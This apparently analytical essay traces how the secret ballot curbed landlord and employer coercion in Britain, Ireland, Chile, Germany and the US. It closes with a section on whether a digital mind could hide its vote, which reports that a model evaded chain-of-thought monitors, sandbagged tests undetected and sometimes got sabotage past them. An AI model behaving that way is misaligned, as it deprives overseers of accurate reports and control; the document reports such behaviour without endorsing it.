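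Random eviction deters each voter less when the group is larger. Suppose twelve tenants vote at the same station, and their landlord somehow learns its total. If he evicts one tenant at random for each hostile vote, a man who votes against him raises his chance of eviction by only one in twelve. With the earlier figures of £20 for the loss from eviction and £5 for the value of a free vote, his extra expected loss is about £1.67, so he votes as he likes.

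The landlord would do better to threaten all twelve with eviction over a single hostile vote. If a tenant expects the other eleven to obey, he knows he will lose his farm if he disobeys, as he would have under open voting. But if he expects somebody else to rebel, he expects to lose the farm anyway and might as well rebel too. Collective punishment can therefore work when every tenant is frightened, but it can easily fail once a few are not. A landlord who carried out the threat would also have to find twelve new tenants.

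Some landlords simply forbade particular tenants to vote. They could check whether tenants obeyed by watching the polling station door, and careful handling of the ballot papers could not prevent this.

### Papers marked outside the station

A patron who got hold of one blank official paper could control a line of voters. The first voter pretends to put his paper in the box but carries it out in his pocket. The patron's agent outside marks it and gives it to the second voter, who puts it in the box and brings back his own blank paper. The agent pays him, marks the new blank and hands it to the third. Each blank paper that comes out is good evidence that a marked one went in. Australians knew this trick as the "Tasmanian dodge".

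The official mark does not prevent this chain, because every paper in it is genuine. Parliament did make it harder to get the first paper out of the station. A voter had to put his paper in the box in front of the presiding officer, and taking one out fraudulently was a crime. Forster also refused to let officials hand out papers before voters came in, as one of the Lords' amendments would have allowed. He said this practice had caused "the greatest inconvenience" in France and America.

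It is hard to say how often anyone tried the trick in Britain. A successful chain left only properly marked papers in the box, so the absence of scandals is only weak evidence that it was rare. The best remedy is to check that the paper going into the box is the one the clerk has just issued. Since 2006 British voters have had to show the presiding officer the number on the back of the paper before casting it, which would expose a swapped paper if the officer compared the numbers.

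### Voters who did not believe it

A tenant deciding whether to obey has to rely on his own estimate of q, which may be far from the truth. Suppose his landlord cannot discover his vote, but the tenant thinks there is a one-in-three chance of eviction if he disobeys. He then expects to lose £6.67 by voting his own way, which is worth only £5 to him, so he obeys. A landlord could therefore keep some of his power after 1872 just by hinting that he could find out how his tenants voted.

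Some reformers expected this. Leatham reported that other supporters of the ballot opposed scrutinies because men who had been coerced would take years "to recover the full use of their consciences". Half a century later, people were still asking whether their votes were secret. Papers Past's *The Ballot Is Secret*, a 1924 newspaper article that apparently settled a bet, assured readers that husbands and wives would never know how their spouses had voted unless their spouses chose to tell them.

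The numbers on ballot papers have added to voters' doubts about secrecy. Voters can see a clerk write down their voter number beside the number of their ballot paper, and some ask why. For the 2010 election, the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, gave polling staff an answer of about 300 words, which is long to recite while other voters wait. M. Maley, an Australian electoral official, thought that in countries with the British system these doubts probably did more harm than actual breaches of secrecy, which were rare.

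An American experiment suggests that such doubts can keep people from voting. Before the 2010 elections, Alan Gerber and colleagues sent registered voters letters explaining how the law kept their votes secret. Among people with no record of having voted before, the letters raised turnout by more than three percentage points, a larger effect than that of an ordinary reminder to vote. They had no clear effect on people who had already voted, perhaps because those people had seen the procedure themselves. The experiment measured only whether people voted, so it cannot show how many tenants kept obeying their landlords because they wrongly thought their votes could be discovered. It does suggest that governments should explain to voters how the ballot is kept secret.

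### Why the voter must be unable to prove his vote

The Lords' proposal for optional secrecy sounded generous because it would let a frightened tenant hide his vote and let a man who was proud of his show it to anyone he liked. Forster himself had defended something similar for London school board elections in 1870, saying that the ballot should protect "all who needed it", and the Duke of Richmond quoted his words back to the government.

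A landlord could order his tenants to show him their ballot papers. Tenants who had voted his way would be glad to, so he could assume that anyone who refused had voted against him. Leatham said that the amended bill would compel dependent voters to vote openly, because they would have no real choice.

Optional secrecy would also have let bribers insist on an open vote. The Marquess of Ripon, who led for the government in the Lords, imagined a briber saying, "You must vote openly; you must afford me a security for your vote." Hansard records his speech and a good argument from another peer that optional secrecy would help a briber more than open voting had. A man who had always voted yellow could sell his vote to the blues, show his paper to the buyer alone, and drop it in the box without his yellow friends knowing.

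Lord Harrowby had the best reply on the other side. He thought that dependent voters could protect themselves by acting together. If all the workers in a factory, or all the shopkeepers in Bond Street, announced that they would vote in secret, no employer or customer could quarrel with any one of them. This might work for a well-organised group, but each member who agreed with the employer would have a reason to show his paper, and once a few did, the rest would be exposed.

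Some Conservative peers were more worried about mobs than about landlords. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that the Duke of Northumberland voted with the government because he thought optional secrecy would lead crowds to coerce voters. Ripon made a similar argument about trade unions, which he expected to march their members to the poll like sheep.

The Act as passed told voters to mark their papers secretly but set no special penalty for a voter who showed his. The Commons had rejected such a penalty by 28 votes. Hicks-Beach thought this made compulsory secrecy a sham, and he was right that a voter could probably have shown his marked paper without going to prison. Canada's election law of 1874 was stricter. It had a section, listed in Hodgins's *Guide to Counting Marked Ballots at Elections for the House of Commons* (1878), that forbade an elector to disclose his marked ballot.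 Under a standard quoted by the Carter Center, which observes elections around the world, officials should disqualify any paper whose contents the voter has disclosed.

Gladstone accepted that nothing could stop a man from telling people how he had voted. He wanted only to make secrecy compulsory inside the booth. A voter who can say how he voted but cannot prove it is free to lie. He can promise his vote to the landlord, vote for the other side and then say that he kept his promise. Specialists in voting systems now use the term "coercion resistance" to mean that a voter can disobey a coercer without the coercer being able to tell.

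### Photographs of ballot papers

With a phone camera, voters can again prove how they voted, as they could before Parliament made the ballot secret in 1872. A landlord or vote buyer can ask for a picture of the marked paper and treat anyone who does not send one as having disobeyed.

A photograph of a marked ballot paper does not prove how the voter voted. He can mark the paper as instructed, photograph it, tell the clerk that he has spoiled it, and get a fresh one. He could also add a second cross after taking the picture, which would invalidate the vote. But a frightened voter may not think of these tricks or dare to try them, so even an unreliable photograph could give somebody power over him. A video that follows the paper into the box would be harder to fake.

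British law has no specific offence of photographing one's own ballot paper. The main rule is still section 66 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which descends from the secrecy duties of 1872. It forbids anyone to persuade a voter to display his marked paper, or to pass on information obtained in a polling station about how someone there has voted. A boss who demanded photographs would very likely break it. The law is less clear about a voter who posts a picture of his own paper, because he may lawfully tell everyone how he voted but might commit an offence if the picture showed the number on the back.

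American rules on sharing pictures of marked ballots vary from state to state. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down New Hampshire's ban. The state could not point to anyone who had recently used such pictures to buy votes, and the court thought the ban silenced many people who only wanted to show their friends whom they supported. The judges had a fair point about the evidence, but vote buyers and sellers both have good reasons to keep quiet, so the absence of complaints is not very reassuring.

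Postal voting is a larger gap than photography, because a voter who fills in his paper at home has no screen and no presiding officer. Section 66 originally protected only what people learned in a polling station or at official proceedings. Parliament extended it to postal papers in the Elections Act 2022, reproduced in *Elections Act*, part of a collection of laws on secret voting from Mexico's Electoral Tribunal. The law can now punish someone who pries into a postal vote, but an employer or a relative who stands over the voter can still see him mark his paper, which the compartments at Pontefract would mostly have hidden despite their gaps.

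## What changed when votes became secret

If landlords had been making tenants vote against their wishes, the landlords' party should have lost the most votes in the places with the most tenants once the ballot became secret. It should have lost few votes anywhere if the tenants had been voting for it willingly.

Suppose that 40% of the voters in one county rent from Conservative landlords, and that a quarter of these tenants would rather vote Liberal but have been afraid to. Once they trust that the ballot is secret, the Conservative share of the vote falls by ten points. In a neighbouring county where only 10% of voters rent from Conservative landlords, it falls by 2.5 points. A bad year for the party would lower its share in both counties, so the useful figure is the 7.5-point difference between the two falls.

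A difference like that would be good evidence of coercion, but finding none is harder to interpret. The tenants may have agreed with their landlords, or they may not have believed the ballot was secret. Liberal and Conservative landlords may also have coerced similar numbers of people, so their parties' losses offset each other.

Aidt and Jensen (2015), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, studied fourteen countries between 1820 and 1913 and found that they were more likely to adopt the secret ballot as they grew richer. A country with average characteristics had a 0.3% chance of adopting it in a given year, compared with 2.6% for an otherwise average country whose income per head was one standard deviation higher. Aidt and Jensen think rising incomes had already made votes more expensive to buy, so politicians who relied on buying them had less to lose from reform. If they are right, some of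 the coercion and bribery that disappeared after these reforms would have disappeared anyway.

### The English and Welsh counties

The Conservatives, the party of most English landlords, won the first general election under the Ballot Act, in 1874. They gained seats even in the English counties, where the ballot should have hurt them most. Cardiganshire and Carmarthenshire, the Welsh counties where Liberals had accused landlords of evicting at least seventy tenants, each replaced a Liberal MP with a Conservative. One of the new members was Viscount Emlyn, the heir of Earl Cawdor, on whose estates eight Liberal campaigners had received notice to quit.

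The Liberals won the next general election, in 1880, and recovered many county seats, including one in each of these two Welsh counties, though Emlyn kept his seat.

The results of 1874 make it unlikely that fear had kept large numbers of farmers from voting Liberal, but they do not rule out a smaller number. Gladstone's government had become unpopular and the Conservatives gained seats across the country, so a few thousand tenants could have switched to the Liberals without anyone noticing. The results of 1880 are just as hard to interpret, because farmers had by then suffered several bad harvests under a Conservative government and had their own reasons to vote against it.

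Changes in who could vote make comparisons over longer periods difficult. The men who gained the vote in 1867 voted openly in only one general election, in 1868. In 1884 Parliament gave the vote to farm labourers in the counties, and the next year it redrew most of the constituencies. A county's 1885 result therefore came from a different electorate, and often a different area, than its 1868 result.

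The ballot could also hurt the Liberals, because many employers in the towns were Liberals. After the Conservatives gained a seat at a by-election in 1873, Lord Salisbury wrote that the ballot had "evidently covered a large number of Liberal desertions". Lexden takes him to mean that working men could now vote against their Liberal employers without losing their jobs. Salisbury was a Conservative explaining a Conservative victory, so his opinion is weak evidence. But if he was even partly right, the ballot's effects would partly cancel out in national totals, because it was freeing Liberal voters in the countryside and Conservative voters in the towns.

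### Home Rule in Ireland

Historians have made much larger claims about the Ballot Act's effect in Ireland. Charles Stewart Parnell, who led the campaign for Home Rule (an Irish parliament within the United Kingdom) in the 1880s, said that Irish voters had been powerless against their social superiors until they could vote in secret. The historian Robert Ensor suggested that Parnell might never have had his career without the Act. The timing fits, since 58 supporters of Home Rule won seats in 1874.

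Hurst (1965), in *Ireland and the Ballot Act of 1872*, objects that Home Rule candidates were already winning under open voting. Isaac Butt, the movement's founder, won a by-election at Limerick in 1871. In February 1872, five months before the Act became law, Rowland Blennerhassett won Kerry, although the Catholic bishop and Lord Kenmare, a great local landowner, opposed him. Kenmare attributed the win to Blennerhassett's money, but Hurst points out that other Home Rule candidates had done as well without that advantage.

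The Home Rule movement also lost some by-elections after voting became secret, including one at Cork in 1876. Hurst concludes that, both before and after the Act, Home Rule won when its supporters were enthusiastic.

Kerry shows that Irish voters could defeat a great landlord even when they voted in public, but tenants are most likely to take that risk in an exciting by-election. In the compliance condition, v, the value of voting one's own way, was unusually high, and crowds made it unpleasant to obey the landlord. In 1874 Ireland had about a hundred seats to fill, and many of the contests must have been duller. A tenant who mildly preferred Home Rule would have needed the secret ballot more than the voters of Kerry did. Hurst himself accepts that a landlord might remember how a tenant voted and later refuse to renew the lease.

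Another historian, Conor Cruise O'Brien, thought that Irish voters did not really trust the ballot in 1874, and that they elected MPs from humbler backgrounds once they did. Hurst replies that if voters did not trust the ballot in 1874, their votes for Home Rule that year prove they did not need it, and if they did trust it, growing trust cannot explain why they later chose different kinds of MPs. This assumes that either all voters trusted the ballot or none did. Some tenants could have trusted it in 1874 and many more by 1880.

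The secret ballot probably helped Home Rule candidates win more seats, and more easily, but it did not create the movement. Ensor elsewhere attributed the rise of Parnell's party to the farming depression and Parnell's leadership.

### Chile in 1958

Chile is a better test than Britain or Ireland because we know roughly how many dependent workers lived in each municipality. Baland and Robinson, whose model explains why landlords could supply votes cheaply, compared election results there before and after Chile introduced an official ballot paper in 1958.

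Before the ballot became secret, each Chilean party printed its own ballot papers, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Voters also had to be literate, so landowners taught their workers to sign their names, registered them, and went with them to the poll. The most dependent workers were the *inquilinos*, who lived on the estate and often inherited their position. An inquilino who lost his job also lost his home, and might have to become a migrant labourer.

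Baland and Robinson had usable figures for 246 of the 295 municipalities. They divided these into two groups, according to whether the ratio of inquilinos to registered voters was above or below 13.4%. They then compared how the right-wing parties, which most landowners supported, did in the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965.

| Municipalities | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Fall |
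|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | 16.2 points |
| More inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | 30.3 points |

The right lost support everywhere, but it lost 14.1 points more in municipalities with many inquilinos. By 1965 these municipalities were voting almost like those with few. In Colchagua, a province of large estates, the right's share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

Municipalities with many other farm workers had not leaned to the right in the same way in 1957. This suggests that the difference came from dependence on a landlord, not from a conservatism shared by all farm workers.

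These figures need some caution, partly because the right had more votes to lose in the estate municipalities. Its share fell by 30 percentage points there and 16 elsewhere, but relative to its starting share it lost 62% and 50%, which is a less dramatic contrast.

The electorate also grew between 1957 and 1965, and nobody recorded how many of the new voters were inquilinos. If most of them came from outside the estates, the right's share would have fallen even if every inquilino had kept obeying his landlord. Baland and Robinson repeated their calculation under six different assumptions about who had registered. The estimated effect had the same direction in all six, but in some it could not be distinguished from chance, especially when they allowed each province its own political trend.

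Politics also changed in other ways over those seven years. The Christian Democrats, a party founded in 1957, became very popular with rural voters in the 1960s. The 1958 reforms also banned some electoral pacts between parties, which could have changed the results without freeing any voters from their patrons.

The 1961 election is useful because it came only three years after the reform. Baland and Robinson found a smaller effect in their detailed calculations for that year, and it was often not statistically significant. But the provincial averages they give in *The Political Value of Land* (2011) fall in the expected order.

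| Provinces | Inquilinos in the farm workforce, 1955 | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central and north-central | 19.4% | 46.1% | 35.7% |
| South-central and neighbouring | 11.4% | 34.2% | 27.6% |
| All others | 5.7% | 26.6% | 26.5% |

The right lost about ten points where inquilinos were most common and almost nothing where they were rarest. The most likely explanation is that landlords had controlled a large number of votes. The Christian Democrats' popularity is only weak evidence against this, because even a party that inquilinos liked would have won few of their votes while landlords could still see which ballot paper a voter asked for.

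After the ballot became secret, a conservative, Jorge Alessandri, still won Chile's 1958 presidential election, beating the socialist Salvador Allende by 33,416 votes. Allende might have won if a left-wing former priest, who took 41,304 votes, had not run.

### The price of land that came with votes

If Chilean landlords had profited from controlling their workers' votes, their estates should have lost value when that control ended. To test this, Baland and Robinson collected 1,117 advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares that ran in the newspaper *El Mercurio* from August 1956 to December 1960.

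After adjusting for inflation, they found that the average price per hectare fell by 36% after the reform. In provinces with an above-average share of inquilinos it fell by 39%, from 207,000 pesos to 127,000. In the others it fell by 20%, from 83,000 to 66,000. They then allowed for the size of each farm, its province and trends over time, and concluded that the presence of inquilinos accounted for an average fall of 24.8%. (Their calculation uses the logarithm of the price, so the exact figure is nearer 22%.)

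This would mean that between a fifth and a quarter of the value of Chilean farmland had come from controlling votes. To check whether that was plausible, Baland and Robinson took the prices that parties had paid for votes in Chilean towns in 1915, converted them to 1957 values, and added up what a landlord could expect to gain from all future elections. On large estates in three provinces, the votes of the inquilinos alone were worth between 4% and 13% of the farm's value. The total reached a quarter only under their more generous assumptions, for example if the landlord also controlled the votes of the inquilinos' wives. But landlords could also get things other than money for votes, such as a seat in Congress or a new road.

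Prices might also have fallen because owners feared that a future government would take their land. Baland and Robinson think this unlikely. Alessandri's government did not threaten the large estates, share prices rose a little after his election, and the law that allowed the state to take a farm simply for being too large came only in 1967.

Inflation is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in land prices. It had averaged 45% a year under the previous president, and people often buy land to protect their savings from rising prices. They had less need to do so once inflation slowed after 1958. If these buyers had preferred the expensive farms of central Chile, where inquilinos were most common, prices would have fallen furthest there whether or not voting was secret. Baland and Robinson admit they cannot entirely disprove this. Their figures are also asking prices, which may differ from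 what buyers paid. The land prices add some support to the election results, but the estimate of a quarter is much less certain than it looks.

### Secrecy on paper in Germany

German men had a secret ballot in law from 1871, when they began electing the Reichstag, the parliament of the new German Empire. But for about thirty years, landlords and employers could often still find out how their workers had voted. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, had favoured giving so many men the vote partly because he expected landlords to control rural votes, which would offset the votes of workers in the towns.

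*Electoral Intimidation by Employers* (Mares 2015) describes how employers controlled their workers' votes. Supervisors marched the workers to the polling place in columns and checked that each man went in with the ballot paper his employer wanted him to cast. The employer's representatives waited nearby with a list of employees and wrote down how each one voted. The employer could then punish those who had voted against his wishes, most seriously by dismissing them.

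This was possible because the parties printed the papers, so a watcher could recognise one by its appearance. The voter also gave his paper to the chairman of the polling station instead of putting it into the urn himself (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq 2016, *An Introduction to Special Issue*), and the chairman had several chances to work out which party had printed it.

In 1903 a new law required standard envelopes and a more secure voting booth. A worker could now walk in with the ballot paper his employer had given him, put a different one into the envelope behind the screen, and come out with an envelope that looked like everyone else's. In 1913 the government standardised the ballot boxes, since badly designed ones had helped officials identify votes.

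In *The Adoption of Electoral Reforms* (2015), Mares gives two reasons why intimidation had lasted so long. The faulty ballot papers and urns let employers see how workers voted, and workers who depended heavily on their jobs had good reason to fear dismissal. In the compliance condition, the faulty papers and urns raised q and the dependence on jobs raised L, but the 1903 reform dealt only with q.

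Mares's evidence comes from a parliamentary commission's reports on disputed elections, and she examined employers' methods in detail for 15% of the contested cases. These reports are a very good source on what employers could do, but a less good one on how many did it, because voters and parties were more likely to complain where the pressure had been bad.

Germany also shows how hard it can be to date a country's secret ballot. Aidt and Jensen use 1913. Teorell and colleagues give no table of dates because most countries introduced secrecy in stages. Sweden required written ballots for direct elections in 1866 and screened booths in 1911, but parties kept printing their own ballot papers until about 1970. A historian who compared German elections just before and after 1871 might conclude that secrecy does nothing for dependent workers, even though those workers did not yet have it.

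### American employers and the official ballot

American workers in the 1880s also voted with papers printed by the parties, often in different colours. *Mind How You Vote, Boys* (Cohn-Postar, 2020) describes how a road-building crew voted in Portland, Maine, in 1880. Their overseer, Staples, followed them to the poll, shouting that they should "vote for your bread and butter". He then stood in the room and watched each man choose a paper and put it in the box. They all voted as Staples wanted, though a bricklayer whispered to the poll workers that he would have voted differently if he could.

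Between 1888 and 1892 nearly every state outside the Deep South passed a secret ballot law. Labour leaders and other reformers had campaigned for these laws largely to stop employers from making a man's job depend on his vote. Cohn-Postar thinks they succeeded. In the 1896 presidential election, the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, alarmed many large employers with his plan to expand the money supply by coining silver. These employers again put pressure on their workers, but they could no longer watch them vote, so they had to concentrate on what workers said about politics, which was less effective.

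The secret ballot was only one reason employers lost this power. Cohn-Postar also mentions that elections became less close, the economy became steadier, and newspapers embarrassed employers who had threatened their workers. A man who lost his job in a steadier economy could more easily find another, so the threat of dismissal was weaker even if his employer learned how he had voted.

The reformers worried mainly about white workers in the North. Southern Democrats had been using the same threats against Black voters since the 1860s, but many white Americans did not treat this as a crisis because they assumed that Black men were naturally dependent. The secret ballot also came later to much of the South, and South Carolina did not adopt it statewide until 1950.

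The official ballot could be a barrier for people who could not read. A man who had voted by picking up his party's coloured paper now had to find names on a printed list. If an official marked the paper for him, his vote was no longer secret, and where the law allowed no help, he might in practice be unable to vote. Some historians think American politicians supported the reform because this barrier would keep many immigrants and Black citizens from voting.

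Aidt and Jensen doubt that excluding illiterate voters was the main motive, because states with better-educated populations were more likely to adopt the secret ballot and should have had fewer illiterate voters to exclude. This is a reasonable argument about why states passed the laws, but a law can exclude people even if most of its supporters had a better reason for passing it. A state with good schools overall could still have many citizens who could not read.

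### Paying people to vote or to stay at home

Secrecy made it riskier to buy a vote, since the seller could take the money and vote for the other side. In 1880 parliamentary commissioners in Britain reported that the secret ballot had not had "the slightest effect in checking bribery", and that many voters now took bribes from both parties. But they saw some hope, because a briber could no longer prove he was getting anything for his money.

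A party could still see who went to the polling station, so it could pay its own supporters to turn up or its opponents' supporters to stay away. Buying an opposing voter's vote changes the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Paying him to stay at home changes the margin by only one, so it should be worth about half as much to the party, but it is much easier to check. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser studied newspaper reports from New York before and after the state introduced the secret ballot in 1890, and found examples of parties switching to paying people to stay at home.

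Bribe prices could show how much less a voter's promise was worth once nobody could check it. According to Teorell and colleagues, Christopher Kam has collected the prices mentioned in British election petitions between 1820 and 1906. A fall in prices after 1872 could mean that buyers no longer trusted sellers, but it could also mean that each vote mattered less in a larger electorate. And petitions include only the bribery that a losing candidate or his supporters thought they could prove.

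If some people had voted only because they were paid, turnout should fall once the payments stop. Aidt and Jensen studied elections for governor in 48 American states between 1870 and 1950 and estimated that the secret ballot lowered turnout by 5.6 percentage points. Votes had been for sale, and one estimate from 1892 suggested that 16% of Connecticut voters would sell theirs, for between two and twenty dollars.

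Turnout fell more in states where people had less schooling. In one estimate, it fell by about seven points where people averaged four years of school and did not fall where they averaged about five and a third. Aidt and Jensen believe that education had made votes more expensive, so parties in better-educated states were already buying fewer. But official ballots were also hardest to use in the states where the most people could not read. The secret ballot may therefore have lowered turnout by stopping bribery, by excluding illiterate voters, or both.

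Aidt and Jensen compared the 1868 and 1874 elections in 65 single-seat British constituencies. Turnout fell slightly, but the drop was small enough that it could have been chance. It seemed to fall more where fewer people lived in each house, which they use as a sign of a rural area. This would fit with more vote buying in the countryside, but the evidence is weak. With only two elections, they also cannot separate the effect of the secret ballot from anything else that changed between them.

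In Germany, turnout rose when the ballot became secret. Aidt and Jensen suggest that the effect depends on what kind of pressure people had been under. People who voted for money have less reason to vote once the money stops, while people who stayed at home because any choice would anger somebody have more reason to vote. We therefore cannot tell from turnout alone whether a secret ballot has made voters freer.

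*The Secret Ballot* (Hutchison 2022) shows that violence changed in a similar way to bribery. Under open voting, thugs could target particular voters, and at Hertford in 1832 they assaulted one man about six times in two weeks. After 1872, they could no longer use a poll book to choose whom to attack, so they targeted places instead. In Birmingham in 1880, hired men posing as special constables blocked the entrance to a polling station in a Liberal area.

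Pontefract, the first town to elect an MP by secret ballot, had no reported violence at the ten general elections before the Act and some at each of the next five. Hutchison does not blame the ballot for this. There were now more political meetings and polling stations where fights could start, and newspapers were more likely to report a riot than the quiet harassment of one voter.

### The spending limits of 1883

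In 1883 Parliament tried to control election money directly. The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act limited each candidate's spending according to the number of electors. In a borough with up to 2,000 electors, for example, the main limit was £350. Candidates had to make nearly all their payments through one named agent, who had to submit accounts. Parliament also banned payments for taking voters to the poll and restricted the number of people a candidate could employ.

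These rules covered payments that the secret ballot could not stop. A party that paid a supporter to vote did not need to see his ballot paper, and it could disguise the payment as a day's wages for carrying messages. After 1883 it could hire only a few messengers, and their wages counted towards the spending limit. A defeated candidate also had an easier case to make in court. He might have the election overturned by proving that the winner had overspent or hired too many people, without finding a voter who would admit to taking a bribe.

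Historians often give this Act more credit than the Ballot Act for reducing corruption, and the commissioners' report of 1880 supports them. The two laws probably reinforced each other, because a candidate with a limited budget had less money to waste on voters who might take his bribe and vote for someone else. Parliament also enlarged the electorate and redrew the constituencies soon afterwards, so buying enough votes to win would have become more expensive even without the spending limits.

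The Act did much less to stop landlords from threatening tenants, because a threat costs almost nothing and would not appear in a candidate's accounts. Tenants still had to rely on the secret ballot for protection.

### When secrecy made a difference

The secret ballot changed results when voters could hide their choice, disagreed with their patron, and had a candidate worth choosing. Germany lacked real secrecy before 1903. Factory workers could vote for the Social Democrats, but their employers could often see how they voted.

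A Liberal stood in Cardiganshire in 1874, when the ballot was far more secret, but he lost. Perhaps some tenants were still afraid, but many others must have wanted a Conservative, or not cared enough about the difference to vote against their landlord even in secret.

By the 1960s, estate workers in Chile had both a secret ballot and an attractive alternative to their landlord's party. The Christian Democrats and their forerunners won an average of 6% of the vote in the central provinces in 1957 and 42% in 1965. Some of these new supporters may have disliked their landlord's party for years without much liking the socialists. Before 1958 they could not have voted safely for the Christian Democrats, who were also too small to be much use to them.

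Secrecy did not help tenants in uncontested constituencies. If the local landowners agreed on a candidate and nobody else stood, tenants received no ballot paper.

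## Whether a digital voter could hide its vote from its creator

Suppose a company creates a digital mind with the right to vote. The company wants candidate X to win, but the mind prefers Y. After 1872, a tenant who disagreed with his landlord could mark his ballot behind a screen and lie about it afterwards. The mind would also need somewhere to make its choice unobserved, but the company may own the computer it does all its thinking on.

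### Three standards of secrecy

Cryptographers had to define secrecy precisely when they began designing elections over computer networks. They use three standards, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot privacy | Someone who only watches the election learns no more about a vote than the totals reveal | The voter can prove her vote to a buyer |
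| Receipt-freeness | The voter cannot prove how she voted, even if she wants to | A coercer can order her not to vote, or demand her password and vote for her |
| Coercion resistance | A coercer who gives the voter orders cannot tell whether she obeyed | The coercer may guess her vote from the totals and what he already knew |

In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994), Tuinstra and Benaloh pointed out that the electronic voting systems of the time, unlike an ordinary polling booth, let voters keep a receipt that proved how they had voted, which made it practical to buy or extort votes. The paper proposed a system without receipts, but other researchers later showed that it did not fully work.

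Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson explained in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2002) that voters can be coerced even in a system without receipts. If a coercer can see who has voted, he can order people not to vote. He can also make them submit random ballots, which helps him in a district where most people oppose his party.

In the JCJ voting system, each voter receives a secret code when she registers. If a coercer demands it, she can give him a false code that looks real and later vote with the real one. Officials discard ballots with false codes without learning whose they were. In *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024) say that designers still use this system as their main model, but report a weakness in the step where officials discard ballots.

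Juels and colleagues also defined coercion resistance mathematically, using a coin toss to decide what the voter does. If the coin lands heads, she gives the coercer a false code and secretly votes as she likes. If it lands tails, she gives him her real code and does not vote. The coercer sees everything the system publishes and guesses how the coin landed. The system is coercion-resistant if the difference between his chance of guessing correctly and what that chance would be in an ideal election, where he sees only the totals, is negligible. This means that the difference shrinks extremely fast as the encryption keys get longer.

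This definition covers only what the voting system reveals beyond the totals. If the coercer could guess correctly 90% of the time from the totals alone, a system that leaves him at 90% still satisfies it. Juels and colleagues imagine a coercer who knows that one voter prefers the Democrats and that everybody else will vote Republican. If a single Democratic vote appears in the total, he knows whose it is, and no voting system can prevent that. The voter's protection depends on how uncertain the coercer is about how everybody else will vote.

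All of these systems assume that the voter has a private moment, or a secret, that the coercer cannot get at. Moran and Naor, in *Receipt-Free Universally-Verifiable Voting with Everlasting Privacy*, treat the polling booth as a channel that nobody can tap. Juels and colleagues need a similar channel for registration, and they assume that the coercer is not constantly looking over the voter's shoulder or monitoring her hard drive. That assumption is reasonable for most human voters, but a digital mind's memories may be stored on a drive that its creator can monitor.

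### Reading the mind

The company might learn the vote by reading the mind's internal states. Researchers can already do something similar with current AI models in simple cases.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

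They repeated the replacement with items from fourteen categories, such as animals and countries. In 88% of trials, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. The patterns therefore help produce the answer. If the same method worked on a digital voter, the company could learn which candidate the voter had chosen before it voted, and perhaps change that choice.

The method finds only concepts that the model can express as a single token, usually a short word or part of one. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity, and Gurnee and colleagues call the method imperfect. Naming a sport is also much simpler than deciding how to vote in an election. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious.

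A mind might try to keep its choice out of its thoughts while the company was watching. Current models do this badly. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the concept was less active than when they told the model to concentrate on it, but more active than when they didn't mention it. A digital voter with the same weakness could give itself away by trying not to think about its choice.

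The reasoning that models write out before they answer, called a chain of thought, may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing, so it is better evidence that Astra can hide its actions than that it usually does.

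Some designs could make models even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a design called a looped Transformer. They worried that other companies would take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. A digital voter with such a design would have more privacy, but a company that could no longer learn much from its chain of thought might still learn the vote from its internal activity, because Anthropic's method does not depend on written reasoning.

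After the election, the company could also use saved records to find out how the mind voted. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving an AI system's complete state at shutdown, so that people could revive it later and give it a better life. If that is too expensive, they suggest keeping enough information to recreate the state exactly, including the random numbers the system used. A company with that information could replay the moment when the mind voted, so someone other than the company would need to hold the records.

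### Controlling the machine

Even without understanding the mind, a company that controlled the hardware could copy the vote before the mind encrypted it, replace it with a vote for X, or pause the mind until the polls closed.

The false code would not help, because the company could see the real code arrive when the mind registered. Encrypting the vote on the company's computer would not help either, because the company could read the vote before it was encrypted.

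In principle, a computer can work on encrypted data that the computer's owner cannot read, though much more slowly than on unencrypted data. Someone other than the company would have to encrypt the mind and keep the key, and the company would have to run a program that it could not inspect.

People outside the company might never find out that it had interfered. If a Victorian landlord had locked up his tenants on polling day, the neighbours would probably have noticed, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison or alter digital minds unseen inside a private computer.

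### Predicting the vote with copies

Even if the company could not see the mind's real vote, it might predict that vote by running copies of the mind beforehand. Bostrom and Shulman note that a population of AI copies with the same motives would provide a lot of data for predicting what those copies will do.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposes determining the loyalties of emulations, which are software copies of human brains, through "exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of their emulation software". The economist Robin Hanson quotes this passage in *Shulman On Superorgs*.

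For example, suppose the company runs 1,000 private trials of an election, and the mind votes for X in 990 of them. The company then creates 10,000 copies, each with a vote. It expects about 9,900 votes for X, with a standard error of about 33:

√(10,000² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000 + 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.01) = √(990 + 99) = 33

In the variance, 990 comes from the trials, because 1,000 trials can only estimate how often the mind votes for X, and 99 comes from chance on election day. The company can be roughly 95% confident that between 9,835 and 9,965 copies will vote for X. The true range is slightly lopsided because the trials produced only ten votes for Y, but the company still knows how the group will vote.

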